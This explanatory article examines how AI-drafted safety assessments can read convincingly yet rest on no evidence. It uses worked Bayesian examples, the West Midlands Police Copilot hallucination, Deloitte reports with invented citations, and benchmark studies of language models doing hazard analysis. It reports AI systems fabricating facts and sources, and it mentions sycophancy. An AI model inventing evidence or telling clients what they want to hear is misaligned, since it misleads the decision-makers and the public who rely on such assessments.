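# Detecting confident but ungrounded AI-written safety assessments

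## What makes a safety assessment grounded, and why can its wording not show it?

A safety assessment is a written judgment of how dangerous or secure something is, which somebody will use to make a decision. The term covers a hazard analysis of a chemical plant (a structured search for ways it could cause harm, usually with a rating for each), a security report on a piece of software, a police risk report on a football match, and the case an AI developer makes for a new model's safety before releasing it. Regulators, insurers, funders and councils act on these documents, mostly without examining the system themselves. Many are now drafted with language models, which can write a fluent assessment of a system when given only its name.

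The safety case is the kind of assessment whose parts engineers have defined best. Its standard definition, quoted in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case therefore contains claims about the system, evidence, and inferences from the evidence to the claims. A recommendation rests on these, such as to approve the system, ban it, or fix a particular problem first. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), safety cases did not have to explain how the design and tests add up to safety until the 1970s, and the explicit layout of claims and evidence followed in the 1990s.

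Guidance from the MOD, Britain's defence ministry, gives several reasons for putting all this in writing: almost all highly complex industries now work under a safety case regime, common law gives written evidence more weight than verbal testimony, and a written record remains when staff leave. These are good reasons, but a document can carry legal weight and remain on file even if nobody looked at the equipment.

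### Grounded claims and filler

An assessment is grounded when it rests on evidence about the particular system, so that its conclusion would probably have been different if the system had been different. Filler fits the genre and the topic but carries no evidence about the system. In a fire assessment of a warehouse that stores lithium batteries, "Lithium cells can overheat, so staff should receive emergency training" is true and sensible, but it is filler because it would fit any battery warehouse. "The sprinkler main delivered half its rated pressure when we opened the valve on Tuesday" is evidence about this warehouse, provided someone did open the valve. A language model can write the second sentence as easily as the first, even if no one tested the sprinklers, so specific detail doesn't prove that an assessment is grounded.

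A grounded assessment can still be wrong, since even a careful inspector makes mistakes, and ungrounded filler is often true. Whether an assessment is grounded also doesn't depend on who wrote it. A model can produce a grounded assessment if it has run the tests and read the logs, and a consultant who never visited the site can produce an ungrounded one.

A decisive claim is one whose falsity would change the recommendation. If the report approves the warehouse because the sprinklers can hold a fire to one bay, the claim about the sprinklers is decisive and the remark about training is not. Most recommendations depend on several decisive claims at once, so a single ungrounded one leaves the recommendation unsupported, even if the others are solid. An assessor also needs more confidence in each claim than in the conclusion they jointly support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*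 (2025) works through a seven-component fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, an assessor has to be about 99.3% confident in every component (0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95).

The warehouse report can fail in four different ways:

- An invented fact. The sprinkler test never took place. When a language model produces false content in the form of fact, the usual word is hallucination; the football match that never happened, in a West Midlands Police report, is an example.
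- A real source that does not support the claim. The test report exists, but it covers the building next door.
- A conclusion that does not follow. The sprinklers passed a test designed for burning cardboard, and the report concludes that they will contain a battery fire.
- A missing hazard. Nobody considered the toxic gas that burning cells give off.

Safety engineers knew about most of the problems on this list before language models arrived. *Assurance 2.0* gives an example of real but irrelevant evidence, in which results are carried over from an earlier system but don't bear on the requirements that have changed since. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts both fallacious reasoning and untreated hazards among its "defeaters", the field's term for reasons to doubt a case. A missing hazard is especially hard to detect because there is no sentence on the page to check.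 A reader who looks for the invented test and can't find it will grow suspicious, but will notice that the gas is missing only if they already know about battery fires.

### What a verdict is worth

A numerical example shows how a grounded verdict differs from filler. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. A grounded assessor writes "acceptable" for 95% of the 900 safe systems and 20% of the 100 unsafe ones, so 855 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass. An "acceptable" verdict therefore lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 10% to 2.3% (20 of 875).

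A writer of filler also writes "acceptable" 95% of the time, but does so whether or not the system is safe. Out of 900 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, 855 safe and 95 unsafe systems pass. Of the 950 that pass, 10% are unsafe, the same share as before the assessment, so the verdict doesn't help the reader judge whether a system is safe.

The two writers' reports differ in their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a given report if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. For "acceptable", the ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, from the grounded assessor and 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, from the filler. By Bayes' theorem, the reader multiplies the prior odds of danger by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 43 after the grounded report but stay at 1 to 9 after the filler's, which provides no evidence about whether the system is safe. *Assurance 2.0*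 recommends a related measure, the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, which divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum. On this measure, the grounded "acceptable" has a weight of 0.65 in favour of safety and the filler's has a weight of zero.

The same holds for alarming reports. When the grounded assessor writes "unacceptable", the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and the chance of danger rises to 64%. When the filler writer uses the same word, the chance of danger stays at 10%, so the warning adds no information.

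Because most systems are safe, the filler writer still gets 860 verdicts out of 1,000 right, compared with 935 for the grounded assessor. They differ only on the unsafe systems, where the grounded assessor catches 80 out of 100 and the filler writer catches 5. Filler also makes grounded reports less useful. If half of all reports are filler and the reader cannot tell which half, an "acceptable" verdict lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only to about 6.3%, even if a grounded assessor wrote it.

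### Paper safety before language models

On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and returned to them in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He told them that the manufacturers had spent four years on the case but left 40% of the risks without proper closure or mitigation, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel could meet pipes at 400 degrees. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the case, and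 very few of them knew it existed.

The review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, put the cost at over £400,000 and called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". The reason it gave was that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record did not show the aircraft was safe, since the airframe was ageing and had a history of fuel leaks. People who assume an aircraft is safe will write "safe" whether or not it is, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Haddon-Cave found the habit well beyond the Nimrod, and said that military safety cases tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. (Language models have a similar tendency, known as sycophancy.) He called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing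 them would stop assuming safety at the outset.

The other well-documented case involves oil spill response plans. After a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the five largest oil companies for their plans, each of which ran to 500 pages or more. Waxman (2010) said in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* that one contractor had written all five, and that four discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. BP's plan also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, four years before the plan's date, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*. Markey said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Edward J. Markey (D-Mass.) at Oil CEO Hearing* that two other companies listed a phone number for the same expert. The federal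 government had still approved BP's plan, as the campaign group PEER noted in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*

Whether the companies could stop a blowout on the seabed and collect the oil mattered more than the walruses that made the headlines. In its plan, BP promised to "assemble a team of technical experts" if nobody on site could control a blowout. ExxonMobil's plan had the same sentence with the company name changed, and Waxman found the same text in Chevron's and ConocoPhillips's plans. BP put its capacity at 250,000 barrels a day, far more than was leaking at the time, but it failed to cope with the real spill. The other companies gave figures of 150,000 barrels or more, which depended on the same contractors and the same stock of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi.

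Identical text can be legitimate, since five companies that use the same depot should all list it. It is a problem when the text would have been the same whatever the facts were. The clearest example is in ExxonMobil's appendix on dealing with the press, which had 40 pages, while the section on removing oil had nine. If reporters asked about criminal charges, staff were to reply, "This was clearly an accident". Stupak (2010) pointed out in *Opening Statement* that the company had prepared this finding before any incident had occurred.

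Safety researchers call the general pattern "probative blindness". Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, define it as safety activity that provides unwarranted assurance, and they find it in everyday safety work as well as in hindsight after accidents. In an earlier talk, *Probative blindness*, McDermid (2014) described it as safety activity that fails to update beliefs about safety. Together, the two descriptions fit the filler writer in the numerical example, whose work reassures people without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. The sociologist Clarke, in *Mission Improbable*, had already called plans that do this "fantasy documents", and his examples include the spill plans from before the Exxon Valdez disaster.

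### What good writing used to show

Readers have long taken good writing as a sign of care, with some reason. Writing eighty coherent pages about a warehouse used to take weeks, and someone who spends weeks on a warehouse will probably notice things about it. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) make a similar argument about science as a whole in *Phantom Evidence*: science could accept persuasiveness in place of evidence because persuasive work was hard to produce, but generative AI has made it easy.

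They also use a likelihood ratio for the work itself, rather than the system, dividing the probability that sound work looks convincing by the probability that unsound work does. Sound work nearly always looks convincing, so the ratio depends almost entirely on how often unsound work does too. Their worked example comes from brain imaging, where researchers try to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. An image generator will supply photorealistic detail even if the brain signal contributed almost nothing. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, realism has a ratio of only 1.06 and is almost worthless as evidence. A stronger test of the same image is whether it can pick out the true picture from 100 candidates. If 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones pass, the ratio is 90. Fluent prose in a safety assessment corresponds to realism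 in this example.

Polishing a safety assessment does not make it better grounded. Information about a system enters the assessment when a person or instrument records a fact about that system. Drafting and editing only process that record, and the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that processing can lose information about the system but cannot add any. A model given a one-line description of a warehouse cannot provide more information about that warehouse than the line and the model's training data contain.

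Picking the best of several drafts, or regenerating a risk report until it reads well, makes convincing wording even weaker evidence that the work is sound. In the paper's running example, an unsound output looks convincing 2% of the time and a sound one 90% of the time, a ratio of 45. If the user makes 20 attempts and keeps the best, the chance that unsound work yields something convincing rises to about a third, and the ratio drops to 2.7.

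Kamitani and Shirakawa's argument is theoretical, with no new experiment to support it. They say themselves that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference and that the brain-imaging case comes from their own earlier work. The one direct measurement they cite for text dates from 2023, when blinded reviewers took 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones; models write much better now. They also say the argument is weaker wherever an independent check is easy. Somebody can test a security report that comes with a working exploit by running the exploit, but there is no such easy check for a prose judgement that a crowd or a chemical plant poses "moderate risk".

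Even before language models, effort was only a weak sign that anyone had studied the system. The Nimrod case took four years and cost over £400,000, and the Gulf plans together ran to thousands of pages. Some of that length may reflect billing rather than effort, since Haddon-Cave mentions length for the sake of "invoice justification". Polish used to be a sign of effort, but language models can now produce it without that effort.

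Language models have probably also removed one kind of clue. Careless copying left references to walruses and a dead man's phone number in BP's plan, where a careful reader could find them. A current model asked to tidy up the plan would most likely delete the mention of walruses, but the plan would still have no method for stopping a blowout.

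## How have ungrounded assessments reached decision-makers?

Fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv were barred from its match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, as West Midlands Police had recommended. In a written report defending the recommendation, the force cited an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. The force later traced the error to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The invented match could not have caused the ban, because the force recommended excluding the fans a week before the report. Some news accounts treat it as a cause, including Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, whose headline places the error "behind" the decision.

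### The Birmingham match

Most of the facts come from two inquiries. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, gave the Home Secretary his preliminary findings on 14 January 2026 in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. He and his inspectors had gathered about 200 documents, held 20 interviews and reviewed recordings of the meetings. The Home Affairs Committee, whose MPs had questioned the police twice, published its own findings the next month in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

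A safety advisory group is a local body that advises on event safety, with members from the council, the police and other organisations. Birmingham's group advises the city council, which issues the football ground's safety certificate. The police first planned for Maccabi's fans to attend. They had good reason to rate the match as high-risk because in early September they received high-confidence intelligence about local tension, including a call among some local people to "arm themselves". They turned against admitting the fans because of the disorder around Maccabi's match at Ajax, in Amsterdam, in November 2024. On 1 October 2025 an officer discussed that disorder with Dutch commanders in a video call that nobody recorded. He told inspectors that he took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away.

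The decision then went as follows:

- 7 October: the silver commander, who was responsible for the operational plan, briefed the advisory group in person. Cooke found nothing materially wrong with what he told them.
- 9 October: the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale for excluding the fans.
- 10 October: the gold commander, who was responsible for the overall strategy, replied in a letter that contained false statements about Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of its questionable material came from an AI search.
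- 16 October: the police briefed the group in person again, without repeating the letter's errors. The group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.
- 24 October: after heavy public criticism, the group met again to consider a written report by the silver commander. This was the document with the West Ham match in it.

The ban stayed in place. The invented match could have contributed to that, since the chair had asked for the report as the basis of "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". It could not have influenced the group's advice of 16 October, but the AI material in the gold commander's letter could have, because it reached the chair six days before that advice. Cooke also thought that the false statements would have been in both commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. AI errors may therefore have contributed to the original ban, but nobody has shown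 how much.

### Eight errors, one of them traced to Copilot

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 officers policed the disorder in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Over 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
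| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals; there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
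| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

In his letter, he attributes only the West Ham match to AI. The figure of 5,000 officers seems to have come from a person confusing two cities. The force recorded the Dutch figure as about 2,000, and the gold commander used that number on 10 October. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later described the figure to MPs as a "professional assumption".

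The claim about the river is worse because the police already had the correct information. The official Dutch reports, which they had assessed, identify the person who went into the water as a Maccabi fan. The same reports contain the correct details about the flags, the taxi driver and the injured officer. Comparing the draft with documents the force had already used would therefore have revealed four of the eight errors.

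The Home Affairs Committee gives AI a larger role than Cooke does. It saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It describes the false claims in the written report as partly AI-generated but doesn't identify which ones. So at least one of the eight errors came from a language model, and possibly several did.

The West Ham match was probably the least important of them, since the police could have deleted the sentence about it without weakening their argument. The claims about Amsterdam were decisive, since the committee calls the force's view of those events the "tipping point". Dutch officers did say that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, and this weighed heavily with the police. But the officers told the committee that they meant the clashes between fans and locals, for which they didn't blame Maccabi's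 fans alone, so the remark didn't support the conclusion the police drew from it.

The force also left out of its evidence to the advisory group intelligence that pointed to a high level of threat against Maccabi's fans, and focused instead on the threat the fans posed. The MPs could see this because they had obtained the intelligence log in confidence, along with a review of the operation by the national football policing unit.

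The high-risk rating was still grounded in intelligence about this particular match, and the police would presumably have rated a quieter fixture lower. But both inquiries attributed the account of how Maccabi's fans behave to confirmation bias, and the Home Affairs Committee concluded that evidence was selected to justify the ban. An account assembled to support a recommendation already made would probably have been much the same if Amsterdam had been calmer. Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism was a motive.

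### Why nobody stopped it

The force had a unit to validate intelligence, but Cooke found that some of the material in the written report never passed through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. The police also asked only the Dutch about Maccabi's fans, although the club had played in other European countries more recently.

The advisory group asked for more explanation when it could have asked where each claim came from. It requested a clearer rationale on 9 October and a full written report after 16 October. Both times it received a document containing false statements, and the second document was longer and contained more of them. The two in-person briefings were mostly accurate. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for the justification afterwards,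 which let the police "further harden their evidence".

Once the errors were in an official document, they spread. An officer told inspectors that the force took its main messages for the media from the silver commander's report. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara repeated the claim about 500–600 fans in a letter to MPs on 21 November.

The force then took six weeks to tell Parliament where one sentence had come from. On 1 December Guildford told the MPs that the West Ham match was the result of "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI. Computing quotes him as saying that an officer had searched the football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled" for earlier matches. If the search of those systems did find nothing, that result was correct. On 12 January he wrote that the match had come from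 Copilot after all. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the people who knew about it did not tell him at first, though others in the force knew by 6 January.

Guildford has since retired, and the acting chief constable paused the use of Copilot across the force, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating five people, three of them (Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff) for possible gross misconduct. The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation had reached no findings at that point. The watchdog also says the 24 October document "underpinned" the ban, which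 fits Cooke's chronology only if "the ban" means the decision to keep it in place.

The inspectorate's final report, published in September, repeats the finding about Copilot and recommends that chief constables introduce robust quality checks on intelligence products made with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends new guidance under which members of advisory groups would declare any use of AI and have a person verify the output. These rules are sensible, but they apply only to text that somebody knows, and admits, came from a model. By Cooke's count, an honest declaration would have drawn attention to only one of the eight errors.

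### Two reports by Deloitte

The consultancy Deloitte had to correct two government reports in late 2025. The Australian one examined whether a government system was working as it should, which is close to a safety assessment, though neither report was one in the narrow sense.

Australia's employment department paid 440,000 Australian dollars for a 237-page review of the IT systems that automatically penalise people on welfare, and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer, with a book he had never heard of on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press that he knew at once the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret" (Newsday, 2025). He found up to 20 errors in the review, including references to nonexistent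 research and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the corrected version, it disclosed that it had used an OpenAI language model through Microsoft's Azure service, and it removed the quotation and the references to the nonexistent reports. Deloitte added a note, quoted in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), stating that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". The department also maintained that the substance stood.

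That may be true if Deloitte's staff based their findings on an examination of the IT systems. In that case, the firm could remove the academic references without weakening the findings, but the references had never supported the findings and only made the report look better researched than it was. Rudge called them "tokens of legitimacy", works that the authors cited but had not read. The fact that the recommendations survived the correction also proves little, because a report with no evidence behind it would keep its recommendations too if somebody deleted its references.

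The invented quotation is more serious. Rudge saw the review as in effect an audit of whether the department was complying with the law, and a court's decision is evidence on that question. Any legal finding that relied on the quotation now needs some other authority. Testing Deloitte's claim would require recording what still supports each finding without the false sources, and neither Newsday nor Paoli reports that the firm or the department did this. The department knows its own systems, so its opinion is some evidence, but it had commissioned the report and was also the subject of it. Deloitte's claim is plausible for the technical findings but unproven for the legal ones.

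The second report was a 526-page study of the health workforce in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which was short of nurses and doctors. It covered topics such as virtual care and incentives to retain staff. The province paid nearly $1.6 million for the report and released it in May 2025. That November, the Independent, a local news outlet, found that it cited papers that don't exist, some of them credited to real researchers who said they had never worked together. The nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors on one of the papers. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes the case.

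Deloitte Canada responded much as Deloitte Australia had, saying that it would correct a small number of citations and that the findings stood. That is harder to accept in the Canadian case, because the Independent found that the report based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on made-up papers. To estimate whether a bonus for nurses is worth the money, you need a figure for how many more nurses stay when they get one. Correcting the reference is enough if the figure comes from a real study and only the reference is garbled, but if a language model generated the figure along with the paper, the conclusion has no basis until someone finds real data, which may support the opposite conclusion.

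The firm also said it had not used AI to write the report, only "to support a small number of research citations". That could mean staff wrote the conclusions first and then asked a model for papers to back them up. This is a guess, but if it is right, the papers could not have informed the conclusions even if they had been real.

### Who noticed, and when

| Document | Who raised the problem | The clue | When |
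|---|---|---|---|
| Police report, claims about Amsterdam | The Sunday Times | Dutch police did not recognise parts of the account | 23 November 2025, 17 days after the match |
| Police report, West Ham match | MPs were asking about it by 1 December | The match never took place | More than three weeks after the match |
| Deloitte, Australia | A university researcher | A book he had never heard of by a colleague he knew | By late August 2025, a month or more after publication |
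| Deloitte, Canada | A local news outlet | Papers that don't exist, by co-authors who had never met on a project | November 2025, six months after release |

The body that received the document did not raise the alarm in any of these cases, and nobody else did so before the decision or publication. The people who noticed the errors had no special method. Rudge knew his colleague's work, and The Sunday Times asked the police force that had been there. Tracing the West Ham match to Copilot was harder than seeing that it was false, and depended on an interviewee who was willing to tell inspectors about its use.

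They also had access to the reports. Deloitte's clients put both of its reports on public websites, and somebody leaked the police report to the press. Many safety assessments go only to the company that commissions them and a regulator or insurer, so an outsider like Rudge never has the chance to notice a strange book title.

Known cases are therefore a skewed sample. They come mostly from public or leaked documents, often about something already controversial, and they nearly always contain an error that an outsider can quickly confirm, such as a reference to a match or a paper that doesn't exist. This can make invented sources seem much more common than they are. Suppose that 100 ungrounded reports are in circulation, and that 30 of them cite an invented source while the other 70 contain only filler or bad reasoning. If outsiders catch a fifth of the reports with an invented source and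 a hundredth of the others, they will find six of the first kind and probably one or none of the second. About nine in ten known cases would then involve invented sources, compared with three in ten of all ungrounded reports. These numbers are hypothetical, but the bias very likely runs in this direction.

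## How often are AI-drafted hazard analyses and security reports wrong, and in which parts?

Measuring how often AI-drafted assessments are wrong requires testing models on cases that experts have already assessed. Scandals can't provide a failure rate, because outsiders mostly catch the assessments with invented sources. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard assessments from real car projects and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. The models nearly always identified the people in danger, but were much worse at explaining how the accident would happen in that particular situation. Even the most accurate model got the official risk level wrong in almost half of the cases.

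### How engineers rate a car hazard

Carmakers use an international standard, ISO 26262, to decide how much safety engineering a malfunction calls for. Engineers imagine the malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things:

- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly the accident could injure people.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often cars get into that situation in normal use.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or anyone else to avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest.

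Together, these ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. A hazard below A is labelled QM, for "quality management", meaning that the carmaker's ordinary quality control is enough. The standard has a lookup table for this, but adding the three digits gives the same result: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. A hazard with a zero for any rating is also QM. Only the ratings themselves require judgement, and an error of one point in any of them can change the level.

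Every SAFARI case involves the same malfunction, unintended drive force. In one, the car is slowing down at 40 km/h near a junction in a town, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C1, which adds up to 8, or ASIL B. A model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but rated controllability C3, which adds up to 10, or ASIL D. Wu and colleagues think the model based its rating on how bad a collision would be and didn't account for the room to avoid one.

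A rough calculation supports the engineers. At 40 km/h the car covers 11 metres a second. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road (at about 7 m/s²) stops after 20 metres, 13 metres before the crossing. The brakes would also have to overcome the unwanted drive force, however. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 m/s², the same driver would need 42 metres and would still be moving at the crossing. The right rating therefore depends on details such as the road surface.

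Models often left such details out. In another case, a car doing 40 km/h is 33 metres behind one doing 20 km/h. The engineers wrote that the car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill urban road and hits the vehicle 33 metres ahead. A model wrote that it accelerates on a "straight urban road" and rear-ends the vehicle ahead, leaving out the distance it had been given. The scenario, as Wu and colleagues print it, doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have had no information about the hill, but it had no grounds for "straight" either. What remains is close to filler, because it would fit almost any rear-end collision in a town.

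### Good on who, poor on how and how much

Wu and colleagues had another language model grade the written answers against the engineers' from 1 to 5, then converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. When the nine models saw three solved examples before each case, they scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the people at risk. This part was easy because the description of each case already lists the other road users. On the causal chain of the hazardous event, no model scored above 0.20, or about 1.8 on the original scale. Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard narratives as plausible and consider the ratings the main weakness. But a score of 0.20 suggests that many of the narratives, though plausible, did not describe the case the model was given.

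The best macro-F1 score for the safety level was 0.261. The F1 score for a single level is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases the model assigned to that level that really belong there) and recall (the share of cases that really belong to that level that the model assigned to it). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

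This matters when most hazards are minor. If 600 of 1,000 hazards are QM, 200 are A, 150 are B and 50 are C, a writer of filler who always puts "QM" is right 60% of the time. Precision for QM is 0.6 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.75, but the F1 for each of the other three levels is zero, so the macro-F1 is only 0.19. SAFARI has a different mix of levels, though it also leans towards QM, and 0.261 is not much better than 0.19.

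OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the macro-F1 of 0.261 and assigned the correct level in 41.5% of cases. One of Alibaba's Qwen models had the highest accuracy, 53.3%, with a slightly lower macro-F1. Wu and colleagues also compared the models with a few fixed rules, such as rating severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules had a macro-F1 of 0.171 on the safety level. Of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, the rules beat five on the safety level, 12 on severity, 13 on controllability and none on exposure. The controllability rule depends only on whether the car has a driver and whether the other road user is within a safe distance.

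### More reasoning, more missed risks

Each model was also tested with an instruction to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). This made the models much more likely to dismiss real risks. Of the hazards that the engineers had rated A, B or C, the models rated 14.9% as QM (needing no special safety measures) without the instruction and 41.0% with it. For hazards rated C, the highest level in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

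Scores for severity and controllability fell for all nine models. Yet the share of cases with the correct safety level rose for at least six of them, more than doubling for the Qwen model, from 23.7% to 53.3%. This is probably because QM is so common. A model that leans towards QM gets more of the minor hazards right and more of the serious ones wrong. Someone choosing between the two methods by accuracy alone could easily pick the one that misses more of the serious hazards.

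The written reasoning would make these assessments look more careful to a reader. It did help eight of the nine models estimate how long a fault can last before it causes harm, which takes more arithmetic than judgement.

The figures cover only one type of malfunction, and another might be easier or harder. Because the labels are so skewed, the scores for the rarer levels rest on few cases. Newer models have since overtaken all nine and may well do better. The nine models also had only three examples and a brief instruction, whereas the engineers had worked together in workshops and probably shared conventions, such as how common a rainy motorway is. Some of the models' errors may be departures from those conventions. The engineers' ratings were not arbitrary, though, since two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest.

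### Earlier tests with STPA

Researchers have been trying language models on hazard analysis since 2023, mostly with a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is designed to catch accidents in which every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of what controls what. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it shouldn't, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or too late. In automatic emergency braking, for example, a brake command that arrives too late or when the road is clear is an "unsafe control action". The analyst then looks for possible causes and writes safety requirements.

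In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 hazard analysis questions about a water heater. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. The share of words in incorrect statements grew with the heater's complexity, from about 11% for the simplest of three versions to 36% for the most complex. One incorrect statement was that the tank's inlet valve does not affect the temperature of the water coming out, although cold water flowing in cools the tank.

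*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with published expert analyses of an emergency brake and an electricity management system. Given only the name of the system and the method, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had listed. When experts examined each answer and asked follow-up questions, the joint analysis contained everything on the published list and more. A prompt that closely followed the STPA format raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points compared with a plain prompt, but it yielded 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than a general-purpose prompt. A reviewer who checks only the listed actions would therefore prefer the STPA prompt and miss its omissions.

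In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, the safety researcher Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. After two hours and 22 rounds of corrections, he had two hazards, while human practitioners had listed three. People new to STPA typically need one to three rounds of corrections. ChatGPT's answers kept including component failures, which the handbook does not count as hazards, along with assurances that they followed the handbook. He worried that most of these wrong results would look reasonable to anyone without STPA training.

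In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone on STPA and on a related method that traces how ordinary variations in people's work combine. Neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers.

All of these studies used models that are now old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The difficulty with combinations of factors is more persistent. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, five models were almost perfect at detecting when one sensor passed its safety limit, but none gave a warning when several sensors were high at once but still below their individual limits. These models were older as well, but controllability in SAFARI is the same sort of problem, since it depends on speed, distance, road surface and reaction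 time together.

Software around the model can prevent some omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every command and every type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. In tests, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model also writes the list of commands. If it leaves out a maintenance worker's ability to switch off the brake, the table will have no slot for the worker and will still look complete.

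### Convincing worksheets for chemical plants

Chemical companies mostly use a different method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments section by section. For each section, the team asks what would happen if, say, the flow were too high, too low or reversed, and records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards in a worksheet.

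Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram and compared the results with an expert's worksheet. The worksheets from all four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, meaning they could really happen in the plant. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, with an average of 34 per worksheet, of which between 6 and 13 would be valid at those rates. For safeguards, the models mostly suggested procedures for staff to follow.

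The gap between 86% and 37% is the clearest evidence in these studies that an AI-written assessment can resemble an expert's and still be wrong. A worksheet for any plant will mention blocked valves, high pressure and operator training, so a model can match much of an expert's text without working out what the pipes in a particular plant do.

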